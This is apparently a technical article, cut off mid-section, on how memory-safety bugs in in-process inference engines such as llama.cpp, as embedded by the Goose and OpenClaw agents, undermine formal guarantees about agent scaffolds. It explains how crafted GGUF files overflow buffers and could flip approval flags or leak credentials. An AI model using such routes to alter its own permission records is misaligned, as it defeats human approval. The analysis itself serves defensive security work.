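# Memory-safety flaws in inference engines that share a process with an AI agent

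## The model call, the inference engine and the memory they share

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It sends text to the model and acts on the reply, for example by editing files, running commands or sending mail. Many agents reach their model over a network. Others load the inference engine, the software that runs the model, into their own process, so the agent and the engine share memory. A memory-safety flaw is a programming error that lets code read or write outside its own buffers. In an engine that shares a process with an agent, such a flaw can expose or alter the agent's data, including its records of what it is allowed to do.

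Research on agent security has mostly dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email and the model's reply then follows them. The stricter defences treat every reply as hostile and check what the agent does with it. They are based on the assumption that only the reply needs checking, which is reasonable if the model runs on another machine. When the model software runs in the agent's own process, that assumption depends on the software having no memory errors.

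### From prompt to reply

The *agent scaffold* is the ordinary program around a language model. It builds prompts, reads replies, enforces permissions and runs tools. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running agents on edge devices, makes the same distinction between a language model and a runtime that maintains context, invokes components and feeds their output into later steps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most scaffolds run. At each turn, the scaffold passes the conversation so far to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a request to call a tool with specified arguments. If the output is a request, the scaffold calls the tool, appends the result to the conversation and repeats the loop. The model executes nothing, and the application decides whether to run a requested tool.

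The *inference engine* is the software that loads a model's weights and computes its output. Common examples are llama.cpp and vLLM. Weights are the numbers produced by training, often billions of them, and the engine reads them from a file. A *model call* is one request from the scaffold to the engine, from handing over the prompt to receiving the reply. During the call, the engine splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. It then uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats until it reaches a stop token or a length limit. Finally, it converts the new tokens back into text.

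The inference engine spends nearly all its time on arithmetic, but much of its code parses a file whose header gives the number and size of the arrays that follow, allocates memory to match, looks up vocabulary entries, and copies text in and out. llama.cpp does this work in C and C++, and memory errors tend to come from mistakes in this kind of code.

### Processes, buffers and pointers

An operating system runs each program as a process and gives each process its own address space, a private set of memory addresses. The processor translates these addresses into physical locations using tables that the operating system controls, so the same address in two processes normally refers to different physical memory. Code in one process therefore cannot address another's data unless the two have set up shared memory.

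This protection applies to the process as a whole. A library runs inside the address space of the program that loads it, with that program's rights to open files, use the network and start other programs. An engine that a scaffold loads this way is *in-process*. Its working data may be a few bytes from the scaffold's permission records, and the hardware does not distinguish between them.

While a program runs, it obtains blocks of memory from an area called the heap. A buffer is a block that holds data, such as the text of a prompt, and a pointer is a stored memory address. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey of memory-corruption attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes a memory error in two steps. First a pointer becomes invalid, and then the code uses it. A pointer becomes invalid when it moves past the end of its buffer, or when the program releases the buffer but keeps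 the pointer.

Bad arithmetic is a common cause of overruns. If a file declares an array whose size in bytes is too large for the program's integer type, the result wraps round to a small number. The program then allocates too small a buffer, and the copying loop runs far past the buffer's end. Reading past the end is an *out-of-bounds read*, which can disclose other data in the process. Writing past the end is *memory corruption*. A *use-after-free* occurs when the program uses a pointer to a block of memory that it has already released. The memory manager may have given that block to another part of the program, which in a shared process can be the scaffold, and the old pointer then reads or overwrites that part's data.

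### The returned-text assumption

The *returned-text assumption* is that a model call can change the scaffold's state only through the text it returns. In a proof that relies on this assumption, the call assigns an arbitrary string to one variable and leaves the rest of the scaffold's state unchanged.

Program logic has a notation for this. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For an ordinary assignment x := e the rule works backwards: take Q, write e wherever x occurs, and require the result beforehand. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) restates that classical rule and extends it to nondeterministic assignment, where a fresh quantified variable stands in for e. A model call under the returned-text assumption is an assignment of this nondeterministic kind:

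```
{ ∀v. Q[v/reply] }   reply := call(prompt)   { Q }
```

Here Q[v/reply] is the formula Q with v in place of reply, and v ranges over all strings.

"Arbitrary" here means "for every string v" (∀v), so proving Q after the call requires showing that Q holds whichever string the call returns. This rules out any claim about what the reply contains, but the proof also doesn't depend on the model's training or on what an attacker put in the prompt, because the strings v already include the worst possible reply.

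"Unchanged" is less visible, because it consists in what the rule leaves out. The substitution touches reply and nothing else. If a fact R does not mention reply, the quantifier has nothing to act on, and the rule shrinks to this:

```
{ R }   reply := call(prompt)   { R }      (reply does not occur in R)
```

Logicians call this a frame rule. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) proves a version for plain program variables, in which a fact still holds after a command runs if the command modifies none of the variables in that fact. *Automated Software Verification of Hyperliveness* (2024) uses the same idea to skip the analysis of large stretches of code, because the states before and after such a stretch differ only in the variables the code modifies.

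The reasoning then depends entirely on the list of modified variables, which in these logics consists of the variables on the left of each assignment in the program text. For a model call, the only such variable in the scaffold's text is reply, but the engine's machine code may modify other memory too.

*An Algebraic Glimpse at Bunched Implications and Separation Logic* (2017) sets out O'Hearn's frame rule from separation logic, which is used to reason about programs with pointers. The rule requires that a command not modify any variable in the fact being preserved. Under the paper's definition of "modifies", a write through a pointer modifies no variable. This is sound within the logic, which keeps named variables separate from addressable memory and accounts for that memory by other means. On a real machine, however, a named variable often has an address too, so a write through a pointer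 can change it.

In practice, memory safety closes the gap. Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017), in *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, characterise it as the property that supports local reasoning about state. They show that a program in a small memory-safe language can neither affect nor be affected by parts of the state that it cannot reach. They also derive a frame rule that holds even when parts of the program are buggy or malicious, though the rule requires a stricter separation between the parts. C and C++ do not guarantee memory safety. Agten, Jacobs and Piessens, in *Sound Modular Verification of C Code Executing in an Unverified Context*, explain that when a program mixes verified and unverified code, a memory error in an unverified module can corrupt the running state and make assertions fail, even if the modules around it have been verified. An agent with an in-process engine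 is such a program, however carefully its developers have checked the scaffold.

### The approval example

Take a scaffold of three lines:

```
approved := false
reply := call(prompt)
if approved then run(reply)
```

A real scaffold would have a step where a person could set `approved` to true. This example leaves that step out, so the safety property is simply that `run` must never execute.

The proof shows that approved = false still holds when the program reaches the third line. The first line establishes it. For the model call, the rule requires ∀v. (approved = false)[v/reply]. Since reply does not occur in approved = false, this reduces to approved = false, which already holds. The conditional executes run only if approved is true, so the call to run is unreachable.

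The argument does not depend on what the reply contains, which could be a command that erases the disk or a claim that the user has already agreed. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal policies, relies on the same separation. The agent never writes approval records, so a model cannot satisfy a policy by stating in its output that the customer approved. The same argument cannot prove a property of the reply itself. Proving that the reply contains no disk-erasing command would require every string v to be free of such commands, which is false.

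Now let the engine have a memory error, and let one stray write land on approved during the call. The call has in fact changed two variables, and a rule that described it truthfully would read:

```
{ ∀v. ∀w. Q[v/reply, w/approved] }   reply := call(prompt)   { Q }
```

When Q is approved = false, the requirement becomes "every truth value w is false", which no starting state can meet, so the proof cannot get past the second line. If the stray value is true, the program runs a reply that nobody approved. The scaffold's three lines of source have not changed, and a reviewer or proof checker who went through them again would find no mistake, because the error is in the rule that the proof used for the call.

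Szekeres and colleagues give a closely related example, in which an attacker logs in without privileges and uses a buffer overflow to change a variable named isAdmin. They class it as a data-only attack because the program's code and code pointers stay intact.

The three-line example makes the attack look easier than it is. An optimising compiler might well delete the last line, since nothing in the code can make `approved` true at that point. Real scaffolds keep approvals in longer-lived records on the heap, and whether a given error can reach them depends on the memory manager and the language runtime. A random stray write is more likely to damage something else or end the process. For a practical attack, whoever supplies the model file or the prompt must control where the write lands and what value it stores, not just trigger it.

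### Published designs that rely on the assumption

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built FIDES, an agent planner that attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to data and checks them before any consequential action. Their formal account of the planning loop contains the returned-text assumption in the type of one function. The loop carries a planner state σ, a datastore d that stands for the outside world, and the latest message. Its two working branches, slightly simplified, are:

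```
query the model:   m' = M(h, T)            continue with σ', d,  m'
call a tool:       d', res = f(d, args)    continue with σ', d', res
```

The model M takes a conversation history h and a list of tools T, and returns a message. The query changes neither σ', which the planner has already produced, nor the datastore d. A tool returns a new datastore d' along with its result, so the definition allows tools, but not the model, to have side effects. Costa and colleagues also count the model as part of the trusted agent configuration, which puts attacks through a malicious model file out of scope. That scope is sensible for a planner that calls a hosted model. An in-process engine, however, could access the labels in memory, and policy checks would be unreliable if it altered them.

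*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) is more rigorous and relies more heavily on the same assumption. It defines a small programming language for agents and proves, using the proof assistant Lean, that the language's interpreter keeps secrets from flowing to public outputs. The interpreter treats the model as an "oracle", a function that takes the number of the call and the conversation so far and returns a string. The theorems allow this string to be arbitrary. They assume nothing about what it parses to, even though the interpreter may execute it as code. The assumption that the call leaves the interpreter's memory unchanged is again built into the function's type, because a function that only returns a string cannot alter the interpreter's variables.

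In live runs, an HTTP request replaces the oracle. Garby and colleagues confine that request to code explicitly marked unsafe, which the proofs treat as another function from conversations to strings. That description fits well when the engine is reached over a network. A developer could replace the request with a function that calls llama.cpp inside the same process. The type and the theorems would stay the same, but the theorems would stop applying to the running program after the engine's first out-of-bounds write.

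The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) reports a smaller case, a heap buffer overflow in a runtime function for reading from files. An integer overflow in the size of an allocation had triggered it. The release fixed the bug and added checked arithmetic on the relevant allocation paths, so that a future overflow of this kind would crash the program rather than corrupt memory. The note reports no attack. Still, code proved correct in Lean runs on a runtime that nobody has proved correct in the same way. Lean's developers also assume that sharing a process is risky. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports a flaw that let a malicious program make Lean's proof checker accept false theorems. The program had to run in the checker's own process, where, the note adds, it already had more direct ways to do this.

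Other designs state the premise explicitly. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, assumes an adversarial model "bounded only by the typed dispatch interface" and requires only one structural property of the runtime, that it can intercept every tool request before the request reaches the host's interfaces. An engine that executes an attacker's code in-process can call the operating system directly, with no tool request to intercept. *Agent libOS* (2026) assumes that the adversary may control the model's output and lists the Python interpreter among its trusted components. A native library inside that interpreter's process must also be trusted, even if it isn't listed.

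*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) comes closest to naming the problem. Its system checks each tool call against permissions and one-use approvals, and its threat model requires that nothing modify the monitor or the path by which calls reach the tools. The system enforces this requirement through the identity of Python objects within one process, which the paper says "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". Native code from an inference engine would be restricted even less.

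A system can also be designed so that the assumption holds. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that keeps the engine and its weights in a separate memory space from the agents and passes results through a shared region. Chrome and Firefox run models in a restricted process. Agents such as Goose and OpenClaw can load llama.cpp into their own process, which removes that separation.

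### Four degrees of breach

Szekeres and colleagues sort successful memory attacks into code corruption, control-flow hijacking, data-only attacks and information leaks. A slightly different scale is more useful for an agent: *crash*, *disclosure*, *corruption of data* and *control of execution*. It adds crashes because bug reports often show nothing more, and it merges code corruption with control-flow hijacking because both compromise the scaffold equally.

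In a crash, the memory error ends the process. This doesn't violate the rule, because a triple guarantees something only if the code finishes. If the engine crashes in the approval example, run never executes. But the crash does break the unstated assumption that the call returns a string. When the engine runs in the same process as the scaffold, its crash also ends the scaffold and erases any record that existed only in memory. *LEANGUARD* records each admitted tool call before the tool runs, so that a single-use operation cannot happen twice while its outcome is unknown, but such a record helps after a crash only if it is stored outside the process. Crashes can also leak information. The theorem of Garby and colleagues allows a secret to influence whether a program terminates, and they show why repetition matters. In CaMeL, an earlier agent defence, they found a retry loop through which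 an attacker could extract a whole secret, one bit per attempt. A supervisor that restarts a crashed agent could serve as the same kind of loop if an attacker managed to make the crash depend on a secret.

Disclosure means that the engine reads scaffold memory that the scaffold never passed to it, and some of what it read gets out, for instance in the reply. The rule still holds, because the reply is still some string and no other variable has changed. But disclosure breaks a companion premise, that the reply depends only on the prompt. Proofs about secrecy need that premise, though safety proofs like the one for the approval flag do not. Both FIDES and the LLMbda calculus treat the reply as a function of the conversation, and label it according to what went into that conversation. If the engine copies a password from a neighbouring buffer into its reply, the reply carries no label for the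 password, and a policy check may let it through. Disclosure can also prepare the way for worse attacks. Operating systems place code and data at randomised addresses so that attackers cannot predict them, and a leaked pointer reveals some of those addresses.

The approval example illustrates data corruption, the degree that directly breaks "unchanged". The engine writes to memory that belongs to the scaffold, and the scaffold keeps running its own correct code on false data. Permission tables and approval flags are obvious targets. A tool's stored arguments or the text of a pending command could also be targeted, since changing them after a person has approved them makes the approval worthless.

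Control of execution means that the attacker decides which instructions the process runs next. *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* (Cheng et al., 2018) makes the usual distinction between control-flow attacks, which take this control, and data-oriented attacks, which corrupt data without taking it. Attackers typically gain control by corrupting a code pointer, such as the return address that determines where execution resumes after a function finishes. Modern systems don't execute memory that holds data, so attackers commonly chain together fragments of code already in the process. Szekeres and colleagues count a hijack as successful once instructions of the attacker's choosing start to run. By then "Unchanged" has failed, and so has the more basic assumption, used in every proof about a sequence of statements, that when one statement finishes, the next one in the text begins.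 After a hijack, the third line of the approval example may never run, and the attacker's code can start programs and open files with the agent's full rights without checking the flag.

Some degrees are also harder to demonstrate than others. A malformed input that overruns a buffer will often cause a crash on the first try. Using the same overrun to write a chosen value to a chosen address can take weeks of work to get past address randomisation and other defences, and sometimes nobody succeeds. Security advisories regularly warn that a flaw could allow code execution when it has only ever produced a crash. That may be a sound warning for people who need to install a patch, but it is not evidence that the flaw allows code execution.

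## Goose and OpenClaw: agents that load llama.cpp into their own process

Goose is an open-source agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In April 2026 its developers announced that it could run a language model with no other program installed. Abati explains in *Private by Default* that Goose now embeds llama.cpp in its runtime. A user selects the Local provider and picks a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Goose downloads the model as a GGUF file, the format in which llama.cpp and related programs store weights, metadata and a chat template (the pattern for arranging messages into a prompt). Goose then loads the file into memory and runs inference in its own process.

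Goose users could already run local models through Ollama, a separate background service, and they still can. Both Ollama and the built-in engine run the model on the user's machine. With Ollama, Goose sends the prompt to another process, while it passes the prompt to the built-in engine through a function call.

### One model call in Goose

Goose's developers write it in Rust, while llama.cpp is C and C++. A program in one language can call code in another through a library known as a binding, and Goose uses a Rust binding named llama-cpp-2. A guide to Goose on the documentation host Mintlify, rather than on the project's own site, shows the main calls. It also places the local engine's code in a folder for model providers inside Goose's main package. A model call follows roughly this path:

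```
agent loop       Rust     builds the messages and the list of tools
local provider   Rust     turns them into a prompt
llama-cpp-2      Rust     passes pointers and lengths to C functions
llama.cpp        C/C++    splits text into tokens, computes, picks a token
llama-cpp-2      Rust     copies the results into Rust values
local provider   Rust     looks for a tool request in the reply
agent loop       Rust     decides whether to run the tool
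```

First, `load_from_file` passes the GGUF file's path to llama.cpp, whose C++ code loads the weights into memory. Then `new_context` allocates working memory for the conversation. Much of this memory stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the engine does not have to recompute them.

Goose estimates beforehand how many tokens will fit. It takes half of the available memory and divides it by the number of bytes that each token needs:

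```
bytes per token = (k + v) × h × n × 2
```

Here n is the number of layers, and h is the number of heads, the units that store results, in each layer. For each token, a head stores two lists of numbers, of lengths k and v, and each number takes 2 bytes. With k = v = 128, h = 8 and n = 32, a token needs 131,072 bytes, so 8,192 tokens need 1 GiB. This matches the guide's estimate for a model with seven billion parameters.

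The engine reads these sizes from the model file, so whoever wrote the file controls them. If the Rust calculation goes wrong, Goose gets a bad estimate or stops. llama.cpp does similar arithmetic in C++ to size its own buffers, and a mistake there can lead to a buffer overrun.

Once the model is ready, Goose prepares the prompt. Some models have learned a format for requesting tools. For the others, Goose describes the tools in the system prompt, and Abati notes that these models can request only shell commands. The binding gives llama.cpp a pointer to the prompt and the prompt's length, and later copies the reply back into Rust strings. Goose then searches the reply for a tool request.

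All of these steps run in Goose's process. Goose can check the numbers and status codes that llama.cpp's functions return, but they don't show whether llama.cpp changed anything else in memory.

### What Rust and JavaScript do not cover

Rust prevents most memory errors in Rust code, but it doesn't protect Goose's data from errors in llama.cpp's C++ code. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that could use the data after releasing it. It also adds checks that stop the program if it indexes past the end of an array. The compiler can't examine C++ in this way, so Rust requires programmers to vouch for calls into foreign code by marking them `unsafe`. A binding can wrap such a call in a function that looks safe from outside. This wrapper can check the arguments and release objects at the right time, but it can't stop a C++ loop from running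 past the end of a buffer.

The compiler checks Rust's ownership rules before the program runs, so they cannot stop a stray write from C++ at run time. The compiler also relies on Rust's rules when it optimises. For instance, it assumes that a true-or-false value is always stored as 1 or 0. If foreign code stores any other value there, Rust no longer defines what the program does.

JavaScript relies more on checks at run time. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, checks array accesses and releases an object only when the program can no longer reach it. But Node.js can load native add-ons, which are compiled libraries that run inside its process without these protections. OpenClaw used node-llama-cpp, a library that loads llama.cpp in this way.

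The scaffold's language affects how close its data lies to the engine's in memory. By default, Rust programs allocate heap memory with the same system allocator that C++ code normally uses, so a Rust string could sit beside one of llama.cpp's buffers. Node.js keeps most JavaScript objects in a separate heap, so a short overrun in C++ would probably damage something else first. A write through a corrupted pointer could reach either heap.

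### OpenClaw's Gateway and the data it holds

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people can message through services such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. Its central process, the Gateway, manages sessions, tools, events and messaging channels. According to OpenClaw's README, tools for the main session run directly on the host unless the user configures a sandbox, which restricts what a process can do.

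An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *llama.cpp Provider* describes a plugin that used node-llama-cpp for in-process text generation and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and OpenClaw uses embeddings to search an agent's stored memory. Computing an embedding also sends text through llama.cpp's native code, but it returns numbers to the scaffold instead of a reply. For these calls, the returned-text assumption would need a counterpart stating that only the returned numbers can affect the scaffold.

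According to the same documentation, node-llama-cpp returned tool calls to OpenClaw for execution instead of running them itself. The two still shared memory, however. The page also mentions the library's "memory-safety checks", which in context are checks that a model and its working data will fit in the available memory, not checks for stray reads and writes.

OpenClaw's release notes from during and just after the engine's move out of the Gateway describe the data the Gateway handles. According to the notes for *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw can switch to another authorised account when one reaches its quota, so it may handle several sets of credentials. It can also take keys from environment variables, which the operating system places in a process's memory when the process starts. New logins for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, save their token in a local store protected by directory permissions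 rather than encryption. An out-of-bounds read could find that token only while a copy was in memory, but an attacker who could run code in the Gateway could open the store itself.

The Gateway also keeps the authoritative record of permissions. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* includes a fix that reconciles the permission choices shown in the browser with the Gateway's state. Before running a tool, OpenClaw holds the request in memory until the tool's name and arguments are complete. Because one Gateway serves many sessions, a memory error during one conversation might expose text from another.

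| Scaffold data in the process | What a stray read could disclose | What a stray write could change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider credentials | Keys and tokens for hosted models | The account or address that a request uses |
| Permission settings and approvals | Which actions the agent may take | Whether the agent asks before it acts |
| Conversation history | Private messages, source code and tool results | What the model receives on the next turn |
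| Pending tool requests | File paths and commands | The command that runs after a person approves it |
| Pointers to the code that runs tools | Addresses that help an attacker get past randomisation | Which code the process runs next |

The last row refers to pointers because operating systems normally make the code itself read-only. The table lists what an in-process engine could reach in principle. The documentation shows that the engine and the scaffold shared a process, but it does not show an attack on any of this data.

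Abati lists not needing an API key among the benefits of local inference, so someone who uses Goose only with a local model may have no provider key to lose. The process still holds the conversation, the approval settings and any pending tool request. Abati also recommends local inference for work with proprietary code and credentials, so for these users the conversation may be the most sensitive data in the process.

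### OpenClaw moves the engine to a server

OpenClaw originally loaded llama.cpp into its own process, but later switched to llama-server, the standalone HTTP server that comes with llama.cpp. In version 2026.4.24, OpenClaw stopped installing node-llama-cpp by default, and local embeddings used it only if the operator had installed it. By version 2026.5.12-beta.1, OpenClaw could start a local model server on demand.

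The release notes for OpenClaw v2026.8.1 list both steps of the later change: "Add in-process local GGUF text inference" and, with a higher change number, "Replace node-llama-cpp with managed llama-server". OpenClaw's version numbers follow the calendar, with v2026.7.1 dated 13 July 2026 (OpenClaw, 2026), so the replacement probably reached most users in August.

Since one release lists both changes, stable releases may never have generated text in-process. A user could still have done so with a beta version or the separately installed plugin. The v2026.8.1 notes also mention a change that lets older llama.cpp plugins load so that an upgrade can repair them, which suggests some people were running those plugins. In-process embeddings had been available for longer, since node-llama-cpp was part of the default installation before version 2026.4.24.

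The release notes list the replacement as an improvement and give no reason for it. The older documentation shows that the native library was awkward to install. It recommended a specific version of Node.js, gave commands for rebuilding the library, and explained that the library belonged in a plugin because ordinary updates could otherwise delete it. Users who wanted to avoid an in-process native dependency could choose Ollama or LM Studio, another program for running local models. These difficulties might explain the change, as might security concerns.

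OpenClaw's *llama-server Provider* once described a server that the user runs as a separate option from one that OpenClaw manages. The later edition of OpenClaw's *llama.cpp Provider* puts both under one provider. For a managed server, OpenClaw installs a fixed version of llama-server, checks the download's integrity, and starts and stops the server itself, as the plugin page for *llama.cpp Provider* also explains. Otherwise, the user supplies the address of a running server, possibly on another machine. OpenClaw sends its requests over HTTP in both cases.

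With this design, a stray write in llama-server damages llama-server's own memory and cannot directly change an approval in the Gateway. A crash is also easier to survive. OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice includes using an external program to restart an embedding server that keeps exiting or that the operating system kills for using too much memory. But a program started by OpenClaw normally runs under the same user account, so an attacker who took control of llama-server could open any file that the account can read, unless a sandbox or another restriction prevented it.

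### Why developers put the engine in the agent

Abati's case for the built-in engine is mostly about convenience. The user installs one application and downloads one model, with no server to start, no port to configure and no background service to maintain. Goose unloads the old model when the user switches to a new one. Abati also mentions privacy, offline use and no usage fees, but a local server can offer those too.

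The stated advantages over Ollama do not include speed. Abati warns that local models are slower than hosted ones and that the first request takes 30 to 120 seconds while the model loads. Sending a prompt to another process on the same machine typically takes milliseconds, so removing that step would save little of the wait.

In-process inference also has some security advantages because it doesn't need a separate server. A server that listens on a port may accept requests from other programs on the machine, and OpenClaw's managed server doesn't require an API key for local connections. An agent that installs a server also needs code to download and unpack it, which can have flaws. OpenClaw's release notes for v2026.9.1 list a fix that stops malformed or hostile llama.cpp archives from writing files outside the installation directory, and mention no attacks.

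For an agent that can run commands, these risks seem easier to manage than a shared address space. A server can require a key, and an installer can verify an archive before unpacking it. The scaffold cannot similarly check each memory access by an engine in its own process.

Many other programs can embed llama.cpp as Goose does. The llama-cpp-python library loads it into Python programs, node-llama-cpp does so for Node.js, and llama.cpp's own repository includes an Android binding. Projects that embed the engine have to keep their copies up to date. The *Changelog* of one package on Hex, a registry for Erlang and Elixir, lists an update that brought in 12 llama.cpp commits at once. When llama.cpp's developers fix a memory error, Goose users get the fix only after the binding adopts it and Goose releases a version with the new binding. Someone who runs llama-server separately can install the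 fix without waiting for the agent's developers.

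## Crafted model files: the llama.cpp parser flaws of 2024 to 2026

llama.cpp has to read a GGUF file, which a stranger may have written, before Goose can send it a prompt. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found several places where llama.cpp could miscalculate a buffer's size from the numbers in the file and then write past the buffer's end. This can damage an in-process agent before its first model call. It can also happen mid-session, when the conversation and approval settings are already in memory, because Goose loads another file when the user switches models.

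### The parts of a GGUF file

llama.cpp relies on ggml, a library for calculating with tensors, which also contains the code that reads GGUF files. A tensor is an array of numbers in one or more dimensions, and a model's weights consist of many tensors. The format's specification from ggml gives a file this layout:

```
header        marker, version, number of tensors, number of metadata pairs
metadata      for each pair: key, type, value
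tensor list   for each tensor: name, dimensions, number type, position of its data
padding       zero bytes up to the next aligned position
tensor data   the weights
```

The metadata describes the model, such as its architecture and author, and can include a chat template, which carries its own risks. Much of it varies in length. A string consists of an 8-byte length followed by that many bytes of text. An array starts with the type and number of its elements, which may themselves be arrays. Each tensor's description gives the number of dimensions, currently at most four, followed by the size of each as an 8-byte number. Each tensor's data must start at a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata sets a different alignment.

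The specification sets some limits, such as 64 bytes for a tensor's name and 65,535 bytes for a metadata key. These limits offer protection only if the program that reads the file enforces them.

### From declared sizes to a buffer

A loader must allocate memory before it copies anything, so it calculates the amount from the numbers declared in the file. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers needs 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes, or 32 MiB. For the metadata, the loader can multiply the number of key-value pairs by the size of the record it keeps for each pair. For a string, it adds one to the length, because C programs conventionally mark the end of a string with a zero byte.

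When the result of a size calculation is too large for the program's integer type, it wraps round. An 8-bit unsigned integer, for example, can hold the values 0 to 255, and after 255 it starts again from 0. If a file declares 16 items of 17 bytes each, the loader needs 16 × 17 = 272 bytes, but the 8-bit integer stores 272 − 256 = 16. The loader therefore allocates a 16-byte buffer and copies 272 bytes into it. The last 256 bytes overwrite whatever lies after the buffer.

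llama.cpp's size variables are 64 bits wide on most machines, so they wrap at 2^64, or about 18 exabytes. No real model comes anywhere near that, and the faulty code works perfectly on every honest file. A crafted file doesn't need to contain exabytes of data, because it only has to declare them. The copying stops when the file runs out, so the overrun may be short and the process may survive it.

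Unsigned integers in C and C++ wrap without warning, so the programmer has to check for overflow before multiplying. In the 8-bit example, 255 divided by 17 is 15, so the loader should reject any file that declares more than 15 items of size 17. Checking the product is too late, because 16 times 17 wraps to 16, which looks like a reasonable buffer size.

### The reports of early 2024

Two security teams reported this mistake to llama.cpp's developers in January 2024. Archibald, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, described six flaws that he had found at the data company Databricks. Five of them received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. In all six cases, the loader used a number from the file without checking it:

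| Flaw | Number from the file | What the loader did with it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-25664 | Number of metadata pairs | Multiplied it by the size of a pair's record |
| CVE-2024-25665 | Length of a string | Added one |
| CVE-2024-25666 | Number of tensors | Multiplied it by the size of a tensor's record |
| CVE-2024-25667 | Number of elements in an array | Multiplied it by the size of an element |
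| CVE-2024-25668 | Number of strings in an array | Multiplied it by the size of a string's record |
| No CVE number | Type of an array's elements | Looked up the element size in a table, possibly past the table's end |

Each of the first five could cause the code to allocate too small a buffer and then copy too much data into it. The sixth could cause it to read a meaningless element size and use that in the same kind of multiplication. Archibald also found that the code rarely checked whether an allocation had succeeded.

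He considered the overflows "fairly easy to exploit". With the metadata pairs, the loader could overwrite neighbouring memory with values from the file or with pointers to data from the file. He judged that an attacker could achieve code execution, but he demonstrated only memory corruption and a crash. When he loaded a test file, the loader damaged the heap, and the process aborted after the memory manager detected a checksum mismatch.

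Cisco's Talos group independently found four of the same mistakes. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) covers the string length, where adding one to the largest possible value gives zero. Talos ran llama.cpp with AddressSanitizer, a testing tool that stops a program at its first invalid memory access, and caught it writing 23 bytes into a one-byte buffer. The report warns that a crafted file "can lead to code execution", but its evidence is the sanitizer's crash log. Separate Talos reports cover arrays of strings, the number of tensors (Talos, 2024) and the number of metadata pairs. Because Talos and Databricks obtained separate CVE numbers for the string flaw, counting CVEs overstates the number of bugs.

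Archibald reported the flaws on 23 January, and the developers merged the patches into the main code on 29 January. Commit 6b14d73 fixes all six. Programs that embed llama.cpp needed the update too. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, advised anyone whose copy of llama.cpp or llama-cpp-python was more than a month old to upgrade.

### CVE-2025-53630: the running total

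The next reports came in the summer of 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a buffer overflow in the code that handles a model's vocabulary. It lies outside the GGUF parser, but a crafted model file triggers it. Build b5662 fixed it. (llama.cpp's developers publish numbered builds every few days or more often, and a higher number means a later build.)

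*CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an overflow in the parser function that reads a GGUF file and prepares its tensors. A write-up titled *CVE-2025-53630*, on t1b4n3's personal site, quotes the faulty loop. For each tensor, the loader compared the declared position of the data with a running total of the sizes so far. It then rounded the tensor's size up to a multiple of the alignment and added it to the total, without preventing the total from wrapping around.

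For example, if one tensor needs 200 bytes and another needs 72, each size fits in the 8-bit counter, but their total of 272 does not, so the counter again stores 16. The check on positions could not catch the error because it used the same incorrect total.

According to NVD, the result can be an out-of-bounds read or write on the heap. In an agent's process, this could expose or corrupt data. The severity score of 8.9 out of 10 partly reflects the existence of a proof of concept, but the entry doesn't describe what the proof of concept achieved or mention code execution. The entry identifies the fix by commit and gives no build number. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists affected builds up to b5853, so a later build should contain the fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* lists two fixed packages because the distribution ships ggml separately from llama.cpp.

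### Two more overflows in 2026

The repair was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), dated 12 March, describes another integer overflow in the same function and calls it a bypass of the earlier bug, whose fix "overlooked some areas". The advisory's title, as given in Vulners' *CVE-2026-27940*, places the overflow in the calculation of `mem_size`, the amount of memory that the loader sets aside for the tensors. This memory can hold llama.cpp's record of each tensor as well as the weights, so the loader adds space for the records after totalling the weights. In the 8-bit example, a total of 250 passes any check for wrapping, but adding 22 bytes of records makes it 272, which wraps to 16, and the loader again allocates a 16-byte buffer.

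According to the NVD entry, when the loader next reads from the file, it writes at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the buffer. The entry contains no claim that anyone used the overrun to change particular data or run code. Build b8146 fixed the flaw.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, appeared twelve days later and describes an overflow in `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates how many bytes a tensor occupies. For certain dimensions, the multiplication wrapped and the function returned far too small a size, in GCVE's example 4 MB instead of exabytes (one exabyte is a trillion megabytes). That size passed the memory checks, and llama.cpp overran the heap buffer when it later processed the tensor.

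The advisory says that this "allows potential Remote Code Execution". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that a proof of concept exists, but did not say that it ran any code. Red Hat's title for the flaw, reproduced on the same GCVE page, omits "potential" and calls it a "Remote Code Execution vulnerability". The attack is "remote" in that the attacker can be anywhere, but it is scored as local because the overflow happens when someone on the victim's machine opens the file.

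Build b7824 fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-33298, well before b8146 fixed the first, CVE-2026-27940, although the CVE entries appeared in the opposite order. An agent that shipped with a build between the two was safe from the second flaw but still exposed to the first. Its developers therefore need to compare build numbers rather than rely on the order of the CVE numbers.

### Why one repair left other paths open

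The overflows of July 2025 and March 2026 belong to one chain of calculations:

```
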